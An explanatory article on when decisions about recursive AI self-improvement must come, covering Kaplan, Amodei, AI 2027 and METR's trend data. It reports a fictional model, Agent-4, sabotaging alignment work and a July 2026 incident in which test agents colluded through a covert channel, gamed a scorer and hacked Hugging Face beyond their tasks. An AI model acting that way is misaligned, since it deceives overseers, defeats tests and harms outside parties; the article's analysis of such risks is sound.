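# The timing of critical decisions on advanced AI before 2030

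## The decision and the claim that it must come by 2030

Researchers and company leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) have said that people must make critical choices about the technology within a few years, often by 2030. The most important, in their view, is whether to let AI systems build their own successors. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief scientist of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made one version of this claim in an interview with Robert Booth for The Guardian in December 2025. Other outlets soon repeated his remarks.

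Kaplan spent the first 15 years of his career as an academic theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation, where he is a fellow. At OpenAI, now a competitor of Anthropic, he then played a leading part in building the language model GPT-3 and Codex, which writes computer code. He is also an associate professor at Johns Hopkins University.

### What Kaplan said

Kaplan described the decision as whether to let AI systems train more powerful versions of themselves with no people involved. Frank Landymore's Futurism article *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom* quotes him calling this "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do", because nobody really knows where the process will end once people leave it.

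Kaplan named two risks. The first is that people lose control of AI systems. They may no longer know what the systems are doing, or whether the systems will stay harmless and leave people a say over their own lives. The second is that the wrong person controls the systems. The Hans India's *Anthropic Scientist Warns* quotes Kaplan imagining somebody who decides "I want this AI to just be my slave", and he added that preventing power grabs matters too. The two risks call for different remedies, because a method that made an AI system perfectly obedient would remove much of the first risk but could make the second worse.

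Kaplan also acknowledged that progress might level off. "Maybe the best AI ever is the AI that we have right now," he told The Guardian, though he added that Anthropic did not expect this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written in mid-2026 by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, describes models stronger than those available when Kaplan spoke and reports no levelling off in any capability the company can measure. Progress could still plateau later, and if it did so early enough, there would be no deadline.

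The claim that humanity will have to decide by 2030 is The Guardian's paraphrase of the interview with Kaplan. In the quotations that Landymore and The Hans India carried, Kaplan calls the decision large and frightening but never mentions a year.

Reporters also paraphrased the fuller range, 2027 to 2030, but attached it to different events. Landymore wrote that people will have to decide by 2030 or as soon as 2027. The Hans India gave the same years for when AI systems start contributing to the development of their successors. The Mainstream's *Anthropic Co-Founder highlights dangers of rapid AI self-advancement and misuse* gave them for when AI becomes able to design those successors. Storyboard18's *Today in AI* (2025) left out 2027 in its headline, which said AI could design its own successor by 2030. Readers can't work out the deadline for a decision from the date of an AI capability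 without knowing how long a response takes to prepare, and none of these reports gave a figure for that.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a program feeds an enormous amount of text to a very large neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers). The network predicts what comes next in the text, and the program slightly adjusts the numbers after each prediction to improve later ones. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks, score its attempts and strengthen whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

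Both stages involve a lot of human work, which Favaro and Clark divide into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computers and monitor the training. Researchers choose which experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. An AI system that built its own successor would have to do all of this, including choosing the experiments.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. It is a matter of degree. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, while people still had a large advantage in deciding which goals to pursue. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

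Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different points on this scale. Fortune (2026) reserves it for systems that design, build and train their successors autonomously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to AI that helps speed up AI research, and by that definition it has already begun. Landymore also distinguishes it from distillation, a common technique in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one. The smaller model more or less catches up with the larger one, so distillation alone does not advance the frontier.

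Kaplan worries about a loop in which an AI about as smart as a person, or smarter, makes a much smarter one, then enlists that one to make the next. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that such a loop might cause, though the loop could also produce smaller gains each time round. The decision to start the loop is separate from how fast it would then go.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. In Landymore's account, the intelligence explosion could produce AGI. But in Kaplan's quoted description, the loop begins with an AI that is already about as smart as the person who made it, so something close to AGI comes first. Kaplan also predicted that AI will be able to do "most white-collar work" within two to three years, which from December 2025 means by roughly the end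 of 2027 or 2028. Building AI models is white-collar work, so this fits a range that starts in 2027. The prediction doesn't show that the range is right, since an AI could handle most office work and still lack the judgement of a good research director.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. According to The Mainstream, Kaplan thinks current alignment methods work well while AI stays at or near human intelligence, but may stop being reliable once AI far exceeds it. Much of the case for a deadline depends on that view.

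### What a claim about timing has to contain

The claim that a decision must come by a certain year combines several claims, each of which can be wrong on its own.

There has to be a named decision, and somebody who can take it. "Society must act on AI" has no deadline because nobody could tell whether society had done so. There has to be an arrival date, the date by which the capability in question is expected to exist. And there has to be a lead time, the time needed to prepare a response, such as a law, a treaty or a safety method, and put it into effect. The decision deadline, the latest date on which a decision can still take effect in time, then follows by subtraction:

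decision deadline = arrival date − lead time

If a capability will exist in January 2030 and a law to govern it takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, legislators have until January 2027 to begin. An error of a year in either estimate moves the deadline by a year, so even a careful forecast of the technology gives an unreliable deadline if the time needed for legislation is a guess. The calculation can also give a deadline that has already passed.

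The subtraction is imprecise because the arrival date is uncertain. Someone who will accept only a small chance of being late has to subtract from an early date in the range, not the middle. Clark, for instance, puts the odds of an AI system training its own successor by the end of 2028 at about 60%. If he is right, a response that takes effect only then will more likely than not come after the capability.

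Finally, a timing claim needs a reason why later would be too late. The formula doesn't include this reason, but it can't establish a deadline without one. Many technologies arrived before the rules that now govern them, and legislators caught up later. A deadline exists only if something becomes impossible, or much harder, after it passes.

### Kaplan's claim, part by part

Kaplan named a decision, but its scope depends on where he would draw the line along the scale of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already made the decision if it is whether AI should help to build AI, but not if it is whether to remove people altogether. A company could also end up removing people without ever deciding to, by handing over one task after another. In December 2026 Kaplan stated his own preference more plainly, writing that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement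 without human oversight". That would still allow AI systems to do nearly all the work, as long as people inspect it and can stop it.

He was much vaguer about who decides. In the paraphrase, "humanity" decides, and humanity has no procedure for doing so. Anthropic can decide for itself, but Favaro and Clark argue that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to agree to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. If only one company declines to start the loop, its competitors still have to decide whether to start it.

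Kaplan's range of 2027 to 2030 may refer to when full recursive self-improvement will arrive. He gives no odds, so a reader cannot tell whether he is nearly sure it will arrive by 2030 or merely finds that plausible. The interview cited a measured trend, in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but that trend alone does not give a date for its arrival. Clark (2026), also at Anthropic, forecast in *Import AI 455* that at least a small-scale demonstration would come within a year or two. The company's own timeline in *When AI builds itself* labels the step at which AI closes the loop "20XX?".

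Kaplan gave the beginnings of an argument for why later would be too late. People can check the work of an AI system that is about as clever as they are. If its successors are far cleverer, people may not notice when something has gone wrong, and so may not know that they ought to stop. They would then need to set conditions before the loop starts. His worry about misuse also supports acting early. The Mainstream links this worry to speed, since AI that advances faster than human science could give whoever controls it a power that others have no time to counter.

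The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark has since put numbers on the first of these arguments. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate each time one generation of AI builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors pass from each generation to the next and that nobody repairs any of them. Favaro and Clark also consider a happier case, in which well-aligned models discover better alignment methods or halt development. It is also unclear what 99.9% accuracy would mean for an alignment method, since a system's aims are not a list of answers to mark. The calculation does support the narrower point that people should keep the ability to inspect and correct each generation before it builds the next, because small faults grow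 if nobody catches them.

Kaplan gave no lead time in the remarks these outlets reported, which is the most serious gap. The table subtracts illustrative lead times from assumed arrival dates of 2027 and 2030.

| Lead time | Decision deadline if the capability arrives in 2027 | Decision deadline if it arrives in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2030 |
| 1 year | 2026 | 2029 |
| 3 years | 2024 | 2027 |
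| 5 years | 2022 | 2025 |

If the response takes five years to prepare, the decision would have to come by 2025, the year of the interview, even if the capability arrives at the late end of the range, in 2030. Landymore instead reads 2027 to 2030 as the period for deciding, so a three-year lead time would put the capability between 2030 and 2033. The decision is therefore considerably more urgent if 2030 is a date for the capability than if it is a date for deciding.

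"Decide by 2030" and "the capability arrives by 2030" mean the same thing only in the first row of the table. That row applies to a single company refusing to start the loop. Favaro and Clark say a laboratory could do this at once, though they think it would accomplish much less than a joint halt. For a halt that rival countries can verify, they point to earlier arms-control regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which took decades to build. If a regime for AI took even ten years to build, the decision to begin was due by 2020 for it to be ready by 2030.

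## Who has said what must be decided, and by when

Kaplan's range of 2027 to 2030 is one of several that company leaders, researchers and campaigners have offered since early 2025. In April of that year, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a fictional story in which a committee at a leading AI company votes on whether to slow down. In September, two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which seeks an international agreement. In October, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a term for AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all intellectual work.

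Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published three long essays in 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June and *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the September essay the day it appeared, in a post reproduced in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Employees of the leading companies had signed an open letter to the US government in July, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

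| Speaker | Date | Decision | Who decides | Deadline or window | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By April 2025 | None named | Nobody named | AGI within five years | None; a forecast only |
| *AI 2027* (fiction) | April 2025 | Whether to keep using an AI that may be deceiving its makers | Ten company and government officials | October 2027 | Warning signs in tests, with a Chinese rival two months behind |
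| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by Yoshua Bengio | September 2025 | An agreement on what AI must never do | Governments | End of 2026 | Human control will become harder to keep |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Nobody named | No date; two conditions for lifting the ban | Risks from lost livelihoods to human extinction |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | December 2025 | Whether AI may train its successors without people | "Humanity", in paraphrase | 2027 to 2030 | Loss of control; misuse |
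| Amodei | January 2026 | Limited rules and chip export controls | Lawmakers, mainly American | No deadline; AI may build its successor in one to two years | Too little evidence yet for stronger rules |
| Amodei | June 2026 | A law that lets government block unsafe models | US Congress | No deadline; "powerful AI" likely in a year or two | Congress can take several years to act |
| Employees of AI companies | July 2026 | Building the tools for a slowdown | US government, with other countries | None | Competition keeps any one company from slowing alone |
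| Amodei | September 2026 | Slower growth in AI capabilities | AI companies, then governments | A far more dangerous swarm of AI agents possible in 6 to 12 months | Faster progress; the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | Slower growth in AI capabilities | AI companies | None | None in his post |

### A committee's vote in October 2027

The decision in *AI 2027* comes closest to the one Kaplan described. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI models to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it work at about 50 times human speed. The safety team then finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been spending effort on sabotaging them. Probes of the model's internal workings also keep flagging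 thoughts about deception.

AI 2027 describes a fictional scenario in which a whistleblower leaks a safety team's memo about an AI system called Agent-4 in October 2027. The White House, already nervous, puts government officials on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders, and the committee must decide whether to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead over China. The chief executive suggests adding safety training and monitoring Agent-4 more closely while continuing at almost full speed.

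The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In the other, the company races on, and its AI eventually kills everyone.

Nobody in the story has much time to prepare. The evidence of deception appears only after Agent-4 is running the company's cybersecurity and the human staff can barely follow its work. A committee can still act on such late evidence because it can restrict the model the same day, but diplomats can't. In December 2027 the American and Chinese governments debate several kinds of agreement and at first do nothing.

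The date of October 2027 deserves less weight than the sequence of events. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than depicted. At the slow end, the story's 2027 events would last until the end of 2031. They prefer the vote to slow down over the decision to race, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

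### An agreement by the end of 2026, and a ban with no date

The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want governments to agree on which uses and behaviours of AI are too dangerous to permit. They include 11 former heads of state and ministers, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Bengio's comment on the call doesn't mention a year, but the call he signed sets a deadline.

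The organisers' sample red lines include a ban on AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, which would directly cover Kaplan's decision. However, the organisers don't endorse any particular red line, so governments could meet the deadline with an agreement that covers, say, nuclear weapons and child safety but not self-improvement.

The organisers chose 2026 because they expect delay to leave less technical and political room to act, while harm across borders becomes more likely. They also cite a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation, in which experts forecast that AI could be able to copy itself and spread across the internet unaided as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. These are reasons to act soon, but they don't favour December 2026 over, for example, June 2027. The date makes more sense as a campaign target, timed to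 a year with an AI summit in India and a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva.

It is also unclear what would count as meeting the deadline. The call's signatories urge governments to make the red lines operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. But under the organisers' timetable, it would be enough by then for the UN General Assembly to invite negotiations, or for a group of willing countries to announce that they were starting talks on a binding treaty. Governments could do either without any rules in force. For their first six months, the organisers report six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, which is useful preparation for a negotiation.

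The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no deadline, but calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to 22 October 2025 and lists Prince Harry, Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the early signatories. A press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, adds that AI tools could still help people flourish and solve pressing problems in the meantime.

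The two conditions determine when a ban should end, but to be of any use it has to begin before somebody builds superintelligence, which many AI companies hope to do in the coming decade. The deadline for deciding on a ban therefore depends on when superintelligence would arrive, which the signatories don't specify. They also don't name who would impose the ban. Hinton could sign both documents without contradicting himself, since governments might agree on red lines in 2026 and keep superintelligence banned for decades afterwards.

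### How Amodei's position changed during 2026

Amodei has written about timing in more detail than the other company leaders in the table, and he changed his position twice in eight months.

In the essay that Axios received before its publication on January 26, he described what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He thought it could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further, and that AI might autonomously build the next generation of AI in the same one to two years. That put the early dates for both between January 2027 and January 2028.

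He recommended comparatively mild action: limited rules, such as requirements to disclose safety information, while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democratic world held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly. Export controls on chips could delay authoritarian countries by a few years, and democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

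By June Amodei wanted a binding law. Independent experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block its release, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. He said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had shown beyond doubt that the danger was real. Because the law would govern release, a company could obey it and still let AI systems build their successors internally, unless the tests for automated research also covered models not yet released.

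Amodei wrote in his June essay that powerful AI is likely if the existing trend holds for another year or two, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He also wrote that Congress can take "several years" to act. If that means three years, Congress needed to begin between mid-2024 and mid-2025 to have a law ready in time. Amodei comes close to admitting this when he worries that early policy actions are at least a year behind the technology.

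He also argues that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have targeted the wrong risks, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. If he is right on both counts, there was never a time when Congress knew enough to start work on a good law and could still have finished in time at its usual speed. He wants Congress to move faster than usual, and he thinks it might, because frightening evidence and public anger have made politicians unusually willing to act. He calls this a "window of opportunity". The organisers of the red-lines call use similar words, but their window closes as AI grows more powerful, whereas Amodei's could close because voters lost interest, even if AI stopped advancing.

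In September he went further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

During a test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, and the evaluation group METR published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

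On 8 July OpenAI began a test of hacking skill, launching tens of thousands of agents and giving each its own piece of software to break into. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given one of these often looked for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in a system meant only for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group.

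About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and were trying less to steal the answers. The counts and motives are less certain than the fact of the attack, because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts.

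Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Six to 12 months from September 2026 is March to September 2027. His scenario assumes agents about as misaligned as those in July but considerably more capable.

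The incident is strong evidence for the first assumption, because hundreds of agents coordinated and ignored the limits of their task. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because breaking into one company is far easier than holding on to much of the internet while defenders, who also have AI, try to take it back. Amodei presents the 6 to 12 months as a worry, without odds or a calculation, so it is weaker than a forecast. But people will be able to check it soon.

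One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, a government that waits for a clearer warning before acting may get a catastrophe instead.

Amodei's estimates of when powerful AI will arrive hardly changed between January and June, except to move later as the months passed. His recommendations changed because he saw more evidence of danger and, by September, of acceleration. He did not set a date for the slowdown to begin or end, but wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment work.

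The obstacle he described in January remains, because the last of his three steps needs authoritarian governments to cooperate and he expects compliance to be hard to verify. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. Because laws take time, he now wants companies to start setting standards while legislators work. This would move the first decision from Congress to a few companies, which can act much sooner but cannot bind anyone who refuses to join.

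### Agreement without dates

Other company leaders have accepted the general idea without saying when it should happen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in late July that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, though OpenAI's official position that week was that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". On 12 September Altman put the need in the present tense, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", but he still gave no date or threshold. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

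The July employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", sets no deadline either, which seems to have helped it attract signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they don't ask anybody to slow down yet. They include Amodei, Kaplan, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter, with comments from people who signed it, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

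Their colleagues at OpenAI gave different reasons for signing. Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Jason Wolfe thought the work was urgent because many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Both can support the same preparations while disagreeing about the timing.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has publicly predicted when AGI will arrive but has not said what must be decided. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that he, Altman and Amodei had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about April 2030, which is close to the end of Kaplan's range.

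Other dates in the debate are for when harm could happen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted by Anderson Morris in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*). A disaster by 2030 would require dangerous AI to exist before then, and any decision to prevent the disaster would have to come even earlier.

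### Why an average of the dates would mislead

These years refer to different events, so averaging them doesn't give an estimate of a single deadline. For example, the average of the end of 2026 for an agreement on red lines, October 2027 for the fictional committee's vote, and April 2030 for the arrival of AGI is early May 2028, a date by which nobody has proposed deciding anything. By then the agreement would be 16 months late, the committee would have voted seven months earlier, and AGI could still be almost two years away.

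Averaging works when people estimate the same quantity and their errors partly cancel out, but the dates here are for a treaty, a law, a committee vote and a forecast. Even one person can hold several of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, signed the red-lines call with its deadline of 2026. He also leads the AI Futures Project, which proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The first date is a target for diplomats and the second is how long he hopes people can delay superintelligence by slowing down, so the 14-year gap doesn't reflect a change in his estimate.

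The decisions also depend on one another, so their order matters more than their average date. Companies that want to coordinate may need help from government first because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A treaty between rival countries needs the monitoring tools that the employees asked for in July. Their request therefore has to be acted on early, but it is one of the few in the table with no date.

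## Estimating the arrival date from measured trends

Nobody has directly measured how close AI systems are to building their own successors, so forecasters pick a related measure that has improved steadily and calculate when it would reach a chosen level if the trend continued. The trend they cite most often comes from METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR originally found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, the rate cited in the interview with Kaplan, but it has since reported a much faster rate.

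### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, which serves as a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

METR first has to measure how long tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable time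 for a task, it uses an estimate.

METR then has an AI model attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models tend to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a smooth falling curve to the results. Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026) in March, gave the formula, which simplifies to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and b that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

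These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group.

### From a trend to a date

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line, and anybody can extend it:

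months to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

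A work-month of 167 hours is 6.2 times the current horizon, or 2.63 doublings. At the current rate, those would take 9.5 months, so the trend would reach this target in early September 2027. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the current horizon, or 6.21 doublings, which would take about 22 months, until around the start of October 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, the dates become June 2028 and July 2030.

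When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it calculated two more doubling times, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table applies all four rates to the 27-hour horizon of November 2026.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024, as estimated in January 2026 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
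| 3.6 months | Recent models, as estimated in November 2026 | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, as estimated in January 2026 | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | June 2028 | July 2030 |

With a work-year as the threshold, changing only the doubling time moves the date from May 2028 to July 2030, which covers most of Kaplan's range. A work-month threshold can also give a date in 2027. A legislature that started in November 2026 and needed two years to act would finish six months after the earliest work-year date, but about 20 months before the latest.

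An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon were 13.5 hours, half the estimated 27, reaching either target would take one more doubling, or 3.6 months at the current rate. Using the old rate instead of the current one delays the work-year target by 21 months.

It is hard to know which growth rate will hold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. That slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

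The research group Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the faster doubling partly reflects what companies chose to train for, and might not extend to research tasks that are harder to train on.

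### What pretraining loss adds

Another trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model, one that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, predicts unseen text. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly because he wants AI companies to base shared limits on it.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of 37%, and the recent model gave it 47%.

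In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to pretraining losses from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

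One worry is that AI may have begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) goes further and argues that the jump looks like a backlog clearing. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

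The record is consistent with that explanation. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. A sevenfold acceleration is less surprising when progress had almost stopped beforehand, and a company that is catching up will slow down again once it has caught up. There is less than a year of data since the bend, so nobody can yet tell whether the acceleration will last.

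Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The change came well before 2026, so it can't explain the recent fall, but it could have made the old line look flatter by hiding some earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.

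Even an accurate loss figure leaves out much of what makes AI useful. Reasoning in writing greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. METR estimated in January that an early GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes. The horizon grew about 60-fold while OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

The record also contains no level of loss at which AI could run its own research. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what capabilities the next levels will bring. He thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But he bases this on an analogy with the sudden progress in mathematics, and he acknowledges that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

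Loss can't fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict perfectly, and nobody knows how low it can go. As it approaches that floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in ability, so the trend in loss could flatten while AI continued to improve quickly. Companies' losses are also hard to compare, because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable figure for its own base model, 0.819, only because OpenAI let it use the same test set and both companies split text in the same way.

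### How reliable the horizons are

Estimates of the longest horizons depend on few tasks. Before the November update, METR's set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

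The new tasks were meant to raise that ceiling. A work-month is still about six times the longest horizon METR has reported, so forecasting even the nearer target requires extrapolating beyond the measurements.

METR also had gaps among its shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that it had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. When Barry later left out all the public tasks, most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

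When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. From the November starting point, that revision alone makes the work-year date about seven months earlier.

The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When Barry altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though these results were better than its real ones. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and without them it could drop more steeply. Barry found that other reasonable curves reduced recent horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times might inflate the best models' horizons by a similar amount, though he could not rule out either no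 effect or a correction as large as 60%. These flaws are serious when comparing two models, but a 60% reduction would delay either target by less than five months at the current doubling time.

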